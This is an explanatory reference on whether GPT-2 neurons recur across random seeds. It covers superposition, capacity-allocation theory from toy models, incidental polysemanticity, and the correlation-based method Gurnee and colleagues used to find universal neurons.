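# Testing theories of dedicated neurons against neurons that recur across random seeds

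## Neurons, features and what a random seed changes

A language model such as GPT-2 contains tens of thousands of neurons, small units that each compute one number from the text so far. Some of these numbers track a single recognisable property of the text, such as whether it is in French, but most seem to track several unrelated properties. Researchers have used very small "toy" networks to work out which properties, or features, should have their own neuron and which should share one. They can test this theory on real models by checking whether independently trained models have neurons dedicated to the same features, and whether those are the features the theory predicts.

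The idea that separate models end up with the same parts is older than the toy models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks that they labelled speculative. The third, now known as the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, came from image classifiers. Neurons that detect curves appeared in four different architectures, and so did neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. They suggested that if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of features and look up the parts of each new model in it. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to study every model from scratch.

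### A neuron in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates that vector layer by layer until the last version yields probabilities for the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The neurons at issue sit in the MLP. Write x for the normalised vector that enters the MLP. A single neuron then does this:

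pre-activation: z = w_in · x + b

activation: a = GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

contribution to the layer's output: a × w_out

The more closely x lines up with the input weights w_in, the larger z becomes, and the bias b shifts the point at which the neuron starts to respond. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, so GELU passes large positive values almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero, with a shallow dip to about −0.17 in between. The neuron adds its output weights w_out, scaled by how active it is, to the token's vector. GPT-2 medium, the larger of the two GPT-2 versions most relevant here, has 98,304 such neurons.

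*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) studies both a neuron's activations, which show what it responds to, and its output weights, which show how it affects the rest of the model. Two neurons can respond to the same inputs but affect the rest of the model differently.

### Features, and neurons that carry several

"Feature" is harder to define than "neuron". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first is any function of the input, but that includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second is any property that a human would understand, but a model may well use properties that nobody has a concept for yet. The third, which they lean towards, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, which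 is a real problem for a test of recurrence because the definition assumes that features reliably get dedicated neurons, and the test is meant to find out whether they do. A safer, weaker definition is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not any neuron is dedicated to it.

A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked that it responds to whiskers and to shiny bonnets separately, rather than to something subtle that cats and cars share.

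A layer with two neurons and two features, "the text is French" and "the token is a number", can illustrate why a network might align its neurons with features. In the aligned arrangement, each feature drives one neuron. In the rotated arrangement, both feature directions turn by 45 degrees, so each feature involves both neurons. With GELU as the activation function and biases of zero, the values are as follows.

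| Features present | Aligned: pre-activations | Aligned: activations | Rotated: pre-activations | Rotated: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (0.84, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.54, 0.54) |
| Number | (0, 1) | (0, 0.84) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.17, 0.54) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.30) |

In the aligned case, the next layer can read "French" correctly from the first neuron alone in all three rows. In the rotated case, the second neuron is polysemantic because its activation is 0.54 for both French text and numbers. The next layer can still get 1 for French and 0 for a number by combining the two neurons with weights of about 1.41 and 0.45. But when both features are present, the same weights give 0.58 instead of 1. No other weights do better on all the rows, because the activation function has transformed the values nonlinearly.

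Without the activation function, the next layer can undo the 45-degree rotation and lose nothing, so no pair of axes is better than any other. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture, typically an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, makes the neuron axes special and makes features more likely to line up with them. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested for a privileged basis in a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated the pre-activations of one layer at random, froze that layer, retrained everything after it, and then repeated this for the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if they had left the frozen layers at random weights.

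The pull towards the axes does not guarantee that features align with them. In the rotated example, two features occupy two dimensions, so both could align with the axes, although the network did not learn that arrangement. Three features could not be represented without overlap, because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for this way of representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap does less harm than one might expect, because a space with many dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, and features that are rarely present seldom interfere with each other. Olah and colleagues had already seen something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that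 mainly detect dogs.

A feature can thus be absent from the network, be in superposition, or have its own dimension. The toy models are meant to predict which of these happens, based on how often the feature occurs and how much it matters to the loss, the error that training reduces.

### What a seed changes

Training starts from random weights and usually involves further randomness in the order of the data and in dropout, which switches off a random share of activations at each step. A computer draws all of these random numbers from a generator that starts from a single number, the random seed. Changing the seed changes the random numbers but not the architecture, the training text or the training settings.

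In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained a 163-million-parameter GPT-2-style model twice with the same seed, on different machines and more than a month apart, and got bit-for-bit identical weights. Two other seeds gave different weights and test losses of 3.673 and 3.654, compared with 3.692 for the original seed. Thomas then varied the sources of randomness separately. Changing only the initial weights spread the losses slightly more (a standard deviation of 0.012) than changing only the randomness after initialization (0.009), but each figure comes from just three runs, so I would not rely on the difference.

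Most of the neuron evidence comes from models released by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021). The center trained five copies of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and five of GPT-2 medium (355 million), each from its own seed, for 400,000 steps on the same open collection of web text. A second family, the PolyPythias, covers five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out that their seeds affect how documents are shuffled as well as the initial weights. The software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so two runs see the same documents packed into different sequences.

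Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed because they assumed that this is the smallest change one can make to a model. A neuron with no counterpart in a model with the same architecture and data is unlikely to have one in a model that also differs in size or training text, so the share of neurons that recur across seeds is a rough upper limit on the share that recur across less similar models. Thomas made a smaller change by keeping the initial weights and varying only the dropout. But a neuron might recur in two such models merely because it started with the same weights. Using different initial weights rules out that explanation and leaves the data and the architecture as the likely causes of any match.

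Changing the random seed also removes any correspondence between neuron positions across models. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 945 in one model to resemble neuron 945 in another, and researchers have to search for its counterpart by comparing what the neurons do.

### Behaviour, information and components

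Two models can resemble each other in what they predict, in the steps of their computation, in what information they hold, or in the individual parts that hold it. Gurnee and colleagues call these functional, algorithmic, representational and implementation universality. The evidence differs a good deal between these levels.

Models trained from different seeds behave less alike than their nearly equal losses suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that different seeds gave to multiple-choice questions, using a score on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full next-token probabilities in the same family of models. Predictions from different seeds became more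 similar while the models learned word frequencies, diverged as the models began to use context, and then slowly converged again. The smallest models never regained their earlier similarity, even though their loss kept falling. Predictions ended up similar across seeds for frequent tokens and function words such as "the", but for infrequent tokens they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Common tokens are therefore a natural place to look for recurring neurons, though this comparison did not measure neurons directly.

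Linguistic information seems more stable across seeds than individual neurons are. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's internal vectors, and recovered similar information from seed to seed. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that any one neuron carries it.

Agreement between individual components is patchy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different initial weights, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and paired each unit in one network with its most similar unit in another. First-layer correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had almost perfect matches and others had no close match. Groups of units often spanned the same small subspace in both networks while the individual units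 within it differed, which is a larger-scale version of the rotated arrangement. Brown and colleagues found that, in all but their narrowest networks, the neurons of two trained models matched each other worse than those of two untrained ones. Neuron axes can therefore be a privileged basis within each network even if different networks use them differently.

Similar behaviour is also poor evidence that models have similar components. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how transformers of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family rely on a few attention heads, whereas in other families the relevant information appears earlier and is spread over many components. These models differ in much more than their seed, so the result supports the general point but does not show how often neurons recur across seeds.

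### From a prediction to a recurring neuron

To test the theory of dedicated neurons against recurring ones, one has to reason in three steps:

1. The theory predicts that features of a certain kind get a dedicated neuron.
2. If every training run dedicates a neuron to the same features, each of those neurons has a counterpart in every other run.
3. A measurement finds the neurons with counterparts, and researchers check whether they carry the predicted features.

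Each step can fail. The prediction comes from tiny networks with synthetic features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The prediction is also primarily about dimensions rather than neurons. Their simplest model has no activation function on its hidden layer, so a feature can have its own dimension without that dimension aligning with any neuron.

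Inferring that dedicated neurons will recur across seeds assumes that different training runs dedicate neurons to the same features. Suppose two features are about equally useful and only one neuron is free. Training with one seed may dedicate that neuron to the first feature, while training with another seed may dedicate it to the second. Each model then has a perfectly dedicated neuron that does not recur in the other. Dedicated neurons also fail to recur if one model has a single neuron for French and another has separate neurons for French verbs and French nouns.

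Measurements can also overstate how similar two neurons are. Olah and colleagues warn that a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector could be highly correlated and still be different features. Two polysemantic neurons could likewise match well because they share one frequent feature, even if their rarer features are unrelated.

A neuron that recurs across seeds is also not necessarily dedicated to one feature. Gurnee and colleagues started from the hypothesis that recurring neurons are more likely to be monosemantic. This is plausible, because if chance decides which features share a neuron, the mixtures should differ from seed to seed. But chance may not decide everything. Cars and dogs can share neurons with little interference because they seldom appear in the same place, and this is true of the images whatever the seed. A mixture with such a cause could recur too.

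Because of these gaps, the finding that only 1 to 5% of neurons in models of this size recur does not by itself count against the theory. Dedicated neurons may exist that differ between runs or that the matching misses. A recurring neuron that carries a single rare and unimportant feature would be harder for the theory to explain, because the theory predicts that feature would be in superposition, and the neuron's existence does not depend on any assumption about what other seeds do. But it is hard to establish how rare and how unimportant the feature is.

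## Which features toy models give a dimension of their own

The prediction that rare, unimportant features end up in superposition comes from a very small autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues trained on invented data. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into fewer numbers and then rebuild the input from them. Because the researchers made up the features, they knew exactly how often each one occurred and how much it mattered, which nobody knows for the features of a real language model.

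### Dedicated, shared or dropped

Each input is a list of N numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero, meaning absent, with a probability called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Its density, p, is one minus its sparsity. The network compresses the input x into D numbers, with D smaller than N, and then rebuilds it:

hidden vector: h = W x

reconstruction: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

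loss: Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², averaged over inputs

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_i, column i of the matrix W, is the direction the network uses for feature i. The importance I_i is a weight the researchers set by hand. A higher importance makes the loss rise more when the network rebuilds feature i badly.

After training, a feature has been dropped if its column has shrunk to zero, has a dedicated dimension if its column is at right angles to all the others, and shares dimensions if its column overlaps with others. One demonstration used five features of different importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged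 as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network keeps the D most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are.

Two features sharing one dimension show why the ReLU matters. Suppose W = (1, −1), so the features point in opposite directions. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and is reconstructed as (0.8, 0), because the ReLU removes the −0.8 that would otherwise appear for the second feature. The input (0, 0.6) is also reconstructed correctly. But (0.8, 0.6) gives h = 0.2 and is reconstructed as (0.2, 0). Sharing therefore causes errors only when both features are present, which happens with probability p² if they are independent.

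When two features are both rare, sharing a dimension can give a lower loss than giving it all to one of them, even if that one is much more important. By this reference's own calculation, sharing with no bias gives an average loss of (I_1 + I_2)p²/6, where I_1 and I_2 are the features' importances and p is their density. Dropping feature 1 and always guessing its mean gives a loss of I_1(p/3 − p²/4). That loss is lower once I_2/I_1 exceeds (4 − 5p)/(2p), which is 1.5 at a density of 50%, 17.5 at 10% and about 198 at 1%.

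Elhage and colleagues also compared these candidate solutions and trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance. Both methods gave sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. Three outside groups reproduced the core results. Tom McGrath, one of the commentators, solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias and found a further outcome, in which the network can give two dense, important features nearly the same direction and confuse them. In a larger experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, rising sparsity pushed the less important features into superposition first and only later affected the most important ones.

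One experiment varied only how often one feature was present. Five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When one feature was present more often, the other four moved away and left it more room. When it was present about 2.5 times less often than the others, the network dropped it and rearranged the rest into two opposite pairs. This is the most direct toy-model evidence that frequent features get more space, though no feature got a full dimension.

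### Measuring a fraction of a dimension

Between a dropped feature and a dedicated one there are many degrees of sharing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure them with a quantity they call capacity:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. If W_i is at right angles to every other column, only its own term remains and C_i = 1. If another column of the same length points the opposite way, the denominator doubles and C_i = 1/2. Three equally long columns at 120 degrees to each other each have capacity 2/3, and the five columns of a regular pentagon each have capacity 2/5. A dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity under the name "dimensionality", and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026)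 shows that the two formulas are identical.

The capacities of all features cannot add up to more than D, and trained toy models seem to come close to this limit. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that across 3,200 runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, the capacities summed to approximately the number of dimensions. But capacity is purely geometric. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not measure how accurately a network can read a feature back or whether the network uses it.

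### How a network should spend the budget

Scherlis and colleagues derive an exact rule for dividing the budget by changing the task. Their network does not rebuild its input. It estimates one number, a weighted sum of the squared features, using D neurons that each square their input:

target: y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

network: ŷ = Σ over neurons of (w · x)² + b

Here v_i is the importance of feature i, and w is the row of W that holds one neuron's input weights. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis k, which is the average of x_i⁴. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large, so it rises with sparsity. The loss is squared error.

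**1. Write the loss in terms of the columns of W.** Let q_i be the squared length of W_i. With the best choice of bias, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (q_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum is the error in the weight that the network gives each squared feature. The second comes from products such as x_1x_2, which are not in the target but the network adds whenever two columns overlap.

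**2. Replace the overlaps with capacities.** By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all features, itself included, sum to q_i²/C_i. Subtracting the feature's overlap with itself, q_i², gives

loss = Σ_i [ (k − 1)(q_i − v_i)² + 2q_i²(1/C_i − 1) ]

Each feature now has a term to itself. The other features affect that term only through how much capacity they leave for it.

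**3. Find the best length for a given capacity.** Setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero gives

q_i / C_i = (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

**4. Equalise the marginal returns.** Adding capacity to feature i reduces the loss at the rate 2(q_i/C_i)². When k is above 3, the ratio q_i/C_i falls from (k − 1)v_i/2 at zero capacity to v_i at full capacity, so each addition helps less. If two sharing features had different ratios, the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from the feature with the lower ratio to the other. At the optimum, all sharing features therefore have the same ratio, λ.

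This gives the following rule for k above 3:

- A feature gets a full dimension if v_i > λ. Even the last bit of capacity is worth more there than it would be to any sharing feature.
- It shares if 2λ/(k − 1) < v_i < λ, with capacity C_i = ((k − 1)v_i/λ − 2)/(k − 3).
- It gets nothing if v_i < 2λ/(k − 1), because even its first bit of capacity would be worth less than λ requires.

The threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to D, so it depends on how many features compete and how important they are. Scherlis and colleagues prove that for each allocation the rule produces, some matrix W realises it. If k is 3 or less, returns no longer diminish, and the best solution gives a full dimension to each of the D most important features and drops the rest. When k is exactly 3, this holds up to ties between equally important features.

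In an example with six features and three dimensions, one feature has importance V and the other five have importance 1. If V is also 1, each feature gets half a dimension. When the first feature just reaches a full dimension, the other five share the remaining two, so each has a capacity of 2/5. Putting C = 2/5 and v = 1 into the formula from step 3 gives λ = 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4), which V must exceed for the first feature to get its own dimension. A similar calculation, with the other five sharing all three dimensions, gives the value of V below which the network drops the first feature.

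| Kurtosis k | Dropped if V is below | Full dimension if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.5 |

A feature that equals +1/√p or −1/√p with total probability p, and is otherwise zero, has variance 1 and kurtosis 1/p. For features of this kind, the rows for 3, 10 and 100 correspond to being present on a third, a tenth and a hundredth of inputs. Making all the features rarer widens the range in which they share dimensions, mostly because unimportant features that would have been dropped now share instead. The threshold for getting a full dimension rises much less and never exceeds 2.5. In general, the upper limit on this threshold is (N − 1)/(D − 1), which is about ten when there are ten times as many features as dimensions.

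The exact numbers depend on the model. Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with ReLU and GELU activations on their task and found diagrams of the same general shape, with an abrupt switch at low sparsity and a region of sharing at high sparsity. In the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with six features in three dimensions, they found features in superposition even when those features were orders of magnitude more important than any other. Part of the gap between the models comes from how they measure importance. I_i multiplies a squared error, whereas the loss in the quadratic model grows with the square of v_i, so a relative importance of 2.5 in the quadratic model is closer to 6.25 in the autoencoder. That difference is too small to explain a gap of orders of magnitude. In both models, more important features get at least as much space, but I would not apply any particular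 threshold to GPT-2.

### Does density matter apart from importance?

Scherlis and colleagues give all features the same kurtosis, so their rule does not cover networks where common and rare features compete. Real features surely differ in how often they occur. Extending the rule to them is simple, and the extension is this reference's own calculation.

Let feature i have its own kurtosis k_i, with every k_i above 3. Since the features are independent, the loss keeps its form, with k_i in place of k in the term for feature i. The best length then satisfies

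q_i / C_i = (k_i − 1)v_i / ((k_i − 3)C_i + 2)

At full capacity, C_i = 1, the denominator becomes k_i − 1 and cancels, so the ratio is v_i. The condition for a full dimension is still v_i > λ, however rare the feature is. A feature with its own dimension suffers no interference, so how often it coincides with other features doesn't matter. Kurtosis does change the lower boundary, which becomes 2λ/(k_i − 1). A rare feature can therefore get a small share of a dimension when the network would drop an equally important common feature.

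Density affects dedication through v_i, which already includes it. The model scales every feature to a variance of 1, which makes rare features larger when they occur. Suppose instead that each feature is +1 or −1 when present, is present on a fraction p of inputs, and changes the target by an amount u each time. Converting to the scaled features gives v = u × p. A feature present on 20% of inputs has ten times the v of a feature with the same effect per occurrence that is present on 2%. Frequent features get dedicated dimensions mainly because they weigh more in the loss, and a rare feature can get one too if its effect per occurrence is large enough.

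More frequent features keep a smaller advantage when the comparison is between features that would raise the loss equally if dropped. Dropping a feature adds (k_i − 1)v_i² to the loss. When this increase is the same for both, the 20% feature has 3.5 times the v of the 2% feature, so it is still more likely to get a full dimension. This matters for experiments on real models because ablation, which removes a component and measures the damage, gives something closer to this increase in loss than to v. If removing either of two neurons does equal damage, but one carries a much more frequent feature, that neuron is the better candidate for dedication.

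Textbook-style summaries tend to state the prediction more loosely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Real networks provide some rough support for this. Elhage and colleagues note that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and presumably rarer. They also find that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic, and suggest that these neurons may distinguish uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, which would be very sparse features. Both explanations were proposed after the observations, and neither is based on measurements of how often the features occur.

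### From a dimension to a neuron

Capacity does not measure whether a dedicated dimension lines up with a neuron, because it depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, and rotating all the directions together changes neither. Rotating W also leaves every output of the autoencoder the same. This is true of the quadratic model too, even though its neurons have an activation function, because its output is the squared length of Wx plus a bias, and a rotation preserves that length. Two features with dedicated dimensions can therefore be spread over two polysemantic neurons without changing the loss.

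*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than by what neurons respond to. The two models discussed so far therefore predict which features get their own dimensions, but something else has to align those dimensions with the neuron axes.

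In separate experiments, Elhage and colleagues tested whether features would align with individual neurons. They first added a ReLU to the autoencoder's hidden layer, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, and trained it with ten features of declining importance and five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. When each was present about 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the other two neurons shared the next three features. Two monosemantic neurons remained at 15%, one at 12%, and none at 8% or below.

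These are the best solutions out of 1,000 training runs at each setting. The researchers say that typical solutions were often similar, but a language model trained from one seed is a single run and may not reach the best arrangement. The toy model is also flawed because rebuilding the input does not require an activation function on the hidden layer. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

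Their next model avoids this problem because it must compute the absolute value of each feature, which now ranges from −1 to 1. ReLU neurons can do this because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and 40 neurons, all the neurons were monosemantic at densities of 100% and 30%. At 3%, a few highly polysemantic neurons carried features of low importance, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. At densities in between, the neurons that carried the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Of the toy-model results, this is the closest to the prediction that a study of recurring neurons can test, since it concerns neurons that compute something and links dedication to importance.

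Two details of this experiment complicate such a test. First, without superposition, the network needs two neurons for each feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so a feature can have more than one dedicated neuron. Second, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron looks dedicated to someone who inspects only the inputs that activate it most strongly, because the secondary features show up at lower activations.

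Elhage and colleagues also found some evidence that the data can lead every seed to mix the same features. Their small autoencoders with two dimensions put features that never occur together in opposite directions along a shared dimension, and gave features that always occur together separate dimensions where possible.

### Neurons assigned by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity and describe it as compatible with the usual explanation, that features share dimensions because there are too few, so both causes could operate in the same network.

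*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier write-up of the work, explains the mechanism in detail. The model is again an autoencoder with a ReLU on its output, but it has at least as many neurons as features, and each input contains only one feature. Training also penalises the absolute size of the hidden activations. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Learning the feature increases each weight in proportion to its current size, whereas the penalty reduces all the weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

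Sometimes the same neuron has the largest starting weight for two features, say dogs and aeroplanes. With m neurons, this happens to a given pair with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both lose the neuron. If the signs are opposite, as they are half the time, the ReLU on the output can tell the features apart, so sharing the neuron does not increase the loss and training does not push them apart. With n features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, and still four out of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched both the trend and, fairly closely, the factor of 1/4. Eliminating such neurons by adding width would take roughly n² neurons.

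Under this mechanism, collisions depend on the initial weights, so they vary with the seed. A rough calculation made for this reference suggests how much this could lower recurrence. With 256 features and 256 neurons, and ignoring collisions between weights of the same sign, a feature has about a 61% chance of avoiding sharing in any one run, but only about an 8% chance of avoiding it in each of five runs. Most features could therefore have a clean neuron in each model while few had one in every model. With 4,096 neurons, the chances rise to 97% and 86%. Actual matching might find more recurrence than this, because a neuron that mixes two features can still correlate well with a neuron that carries only one of them.

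It is unclear how far the mechanism applies to GPT-2. In a discussion below the write-up, one reader predicted that incidental polysemanticity would largely disappear if features could occur together, since sharing a neuron would then be a disadvantage. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. The researchers acknowledge in the write-up that penalties on activations are not the main reason why neuron axes are special in modern networks, although Lecomte and colleagues later showed that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as these penalties. All the features in the model are also equally frequent and important, so it cannot show whether more important features are more likely to keep a neuron of their own.

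*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that initialisation can affect how many neurons are dedicated to a single feature. In a task with 512 features, networks that began with a negative average bias ended up with many more monosemantic neurons than networks that began with an average bias of zero. Their loss was no higher, even when there were fewer neurons than features, so the loss alone did not determine how many neurons were dedicated. But researchers choose the average bias, and it would normally be the same for every seed, so the result does not show how much the choice of features differs between seeds.

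### Predictions about recurring neurons

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a capacity budget to single neurons that recur across models. It gives each feature an isolation score s, which is the variance the feature contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance all other features contribute to that neuron. In the paper's model, a network maximises the sum of w × log(1 + s) over all features, where w is a feature's importance, and the sum of the scores cannot exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons.

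The solution again equalises marginal returns, so w/(1 + s) has the same value for every feature with a score above zero. The most important features therefore have the highest scores, and those below a cutoff have a score of zero. If s is above 1, the feature accounts for more than half of the neuron's variance, so no other feature can do the same for that neuron. Dravid and colleagues then assume that separately trained networks share one ranking of features by importance but mix the less important ones in different ways. Under these assumptions, neurons dominated by one important feature recur and mixed neurons mostly do not. The toy model also yields predictions about model size, which need separate evidence.

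The assumption about mixtures is the weak point, because results from the small autoencoders suggest that some mixtures could recur too. The model also does not explain why features should line up with neurons, because it already assumes a budget for isolating features in single neurons.

Another prediction is that features that switch or scale other components should get their own neurons. The argument is that an error in such a feature would spread to everything it controls. This prediction does not follow from any of the storage models here. In the autoencoder, each feature's error adds separately to the loss, and in the quadratic model, each feature adds separately to the target, so no feature determines whether another one counts. Representing a gating feature by giving it high importance would assume the conclusion. A derivation would need a task in which features act on each other.

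The table shows what each idea implies for the neurons that recur in comparisons such as the one by Gurnee and colleagues. Nobody has measured the importance or density of real features directly, so researchers use proxies such as ablation damage and activation frequency. Activation frequency is a property of a neuron and may differ a good deal from the density of the feature the neuron carries.

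| Idea | Reason | What recurring neurons should be like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | A feature gets a full dimension if v > λ | Removing them hurts the loss more than removing comparable neurons | Removing them does no more damage than removing comparable neurons |
| Density | At equal effect per occurrence, frequent features have a higher v | They mostly carry common features | Many carry rare features that have little effect when they occur |
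| Gating | Errors in a control feature would spread; the storage models do not derive this | Many switch or scale other components | They do so no more often than other neurons |
| Chance | Initial weights decide which features collide on a neuron | Few features have a clean neuron in every seed, even if most have one in each model | The same features get clean neurons in nearly every seed |

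## Matching neurons between models trained from different seeds

To test any of these predictions, researchers need to know which neurons recur. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed and compared the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in each of the other four.

### Correlating every pair of neurons

They used the Stanford models, which were trained on OpenWebText. For each model size, they took copy a as the reference and searched the other four copies, b to e, for counterparts to its neurons. They repeated the experiment with Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but was trained on a different dataset, the Pile, and without dropout.

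They ran the models on the same 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set, leaving out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each text. If x is the activation of a neuron in model a, and y is the activation of a neuron in another model on the same token, their Pearson correlation is

ρ = [average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ)] / (σ_x σ_y)

where x̄ and ȳ are the neurons' mean activations and σ_x and σ_y their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. It ignores scale, so a neuron that is always twice as active as its counterpart still matches it perfectly. It could miss nonlinear relations, but this seems to matter little. When Li and colleagues matched units in image classifiers by mutual information, which does capture such relations, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed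 the same.

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, which makes about 9.7 billion pairs for every two models. Gurnee and colleagues put the storage needed for two models' activations at 36 petabytes. At two bytes per activation it comes to about 39 trillion bytes, or 36 terabytes in binary units, so "petabytes" is probably a slip. They avoided storing the activations at all by rewriting the correlation in terms of sums over the n tokens:

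ρ = (Σxy − n x̄ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n x̄²) √(Σy² − n ȳ²))

Suppose neuron x's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and neuron y's are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Both means are 1, Σx² is 10, Σy² is 8 and Σxy is 8. The correlation is (8 − 4)/(√6 × √4), or 0.82. A computer can add each token's contribution to these sums and then discard its activations. It keeps only a mean and a sum of squares for each neuron, and a sum of products for each pair. At four bytes each, the sums of products take up about 39 gigabytes, a thousandth of the space the activations would need.

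### Subtracting a rotated baseline

For each neuron in model a, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the highest correlation with any neuron in any layer of the other model. The best of 98,304 candidates will look like a good match partly because there are so many. Neurons share broad patterns, such as a tendency to respond to common words, so a neuron can correlate moderately with many others without having a real counterpart. Sampling noise adds little, since with 100 million independent tokens it would raise the highest correlation among that many unrelated candidates only to about 0.0004.

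The researchers therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation when the layer has thousands of neurons. This replaces the neurons with an equal number of new units, each a random mixture of the whole layer, and together the new units hold the same information. If features in GPT-2 did not tend to line up with neurons, these mixtures would match neurons in model a about as well as real neurons do.

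The excess correlation of a neuron is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the other models:

excess correlation = average over models of (best ρ with a neuron − best ρ with a rotated unit)

The values below are invented to show the calculation for one neuron in model a.

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
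| Best rotated unit | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

This neuron counts as universal because its excess correlation of 0.57 is above the threshold of 0.5. The formula averages over models, so a neuron can pass without a counterpart in every seed. For example, a neuron with best correlations of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 and a baseline of 0.20 has an excess correlation of 0.55, even though the last model has no similar neuron.

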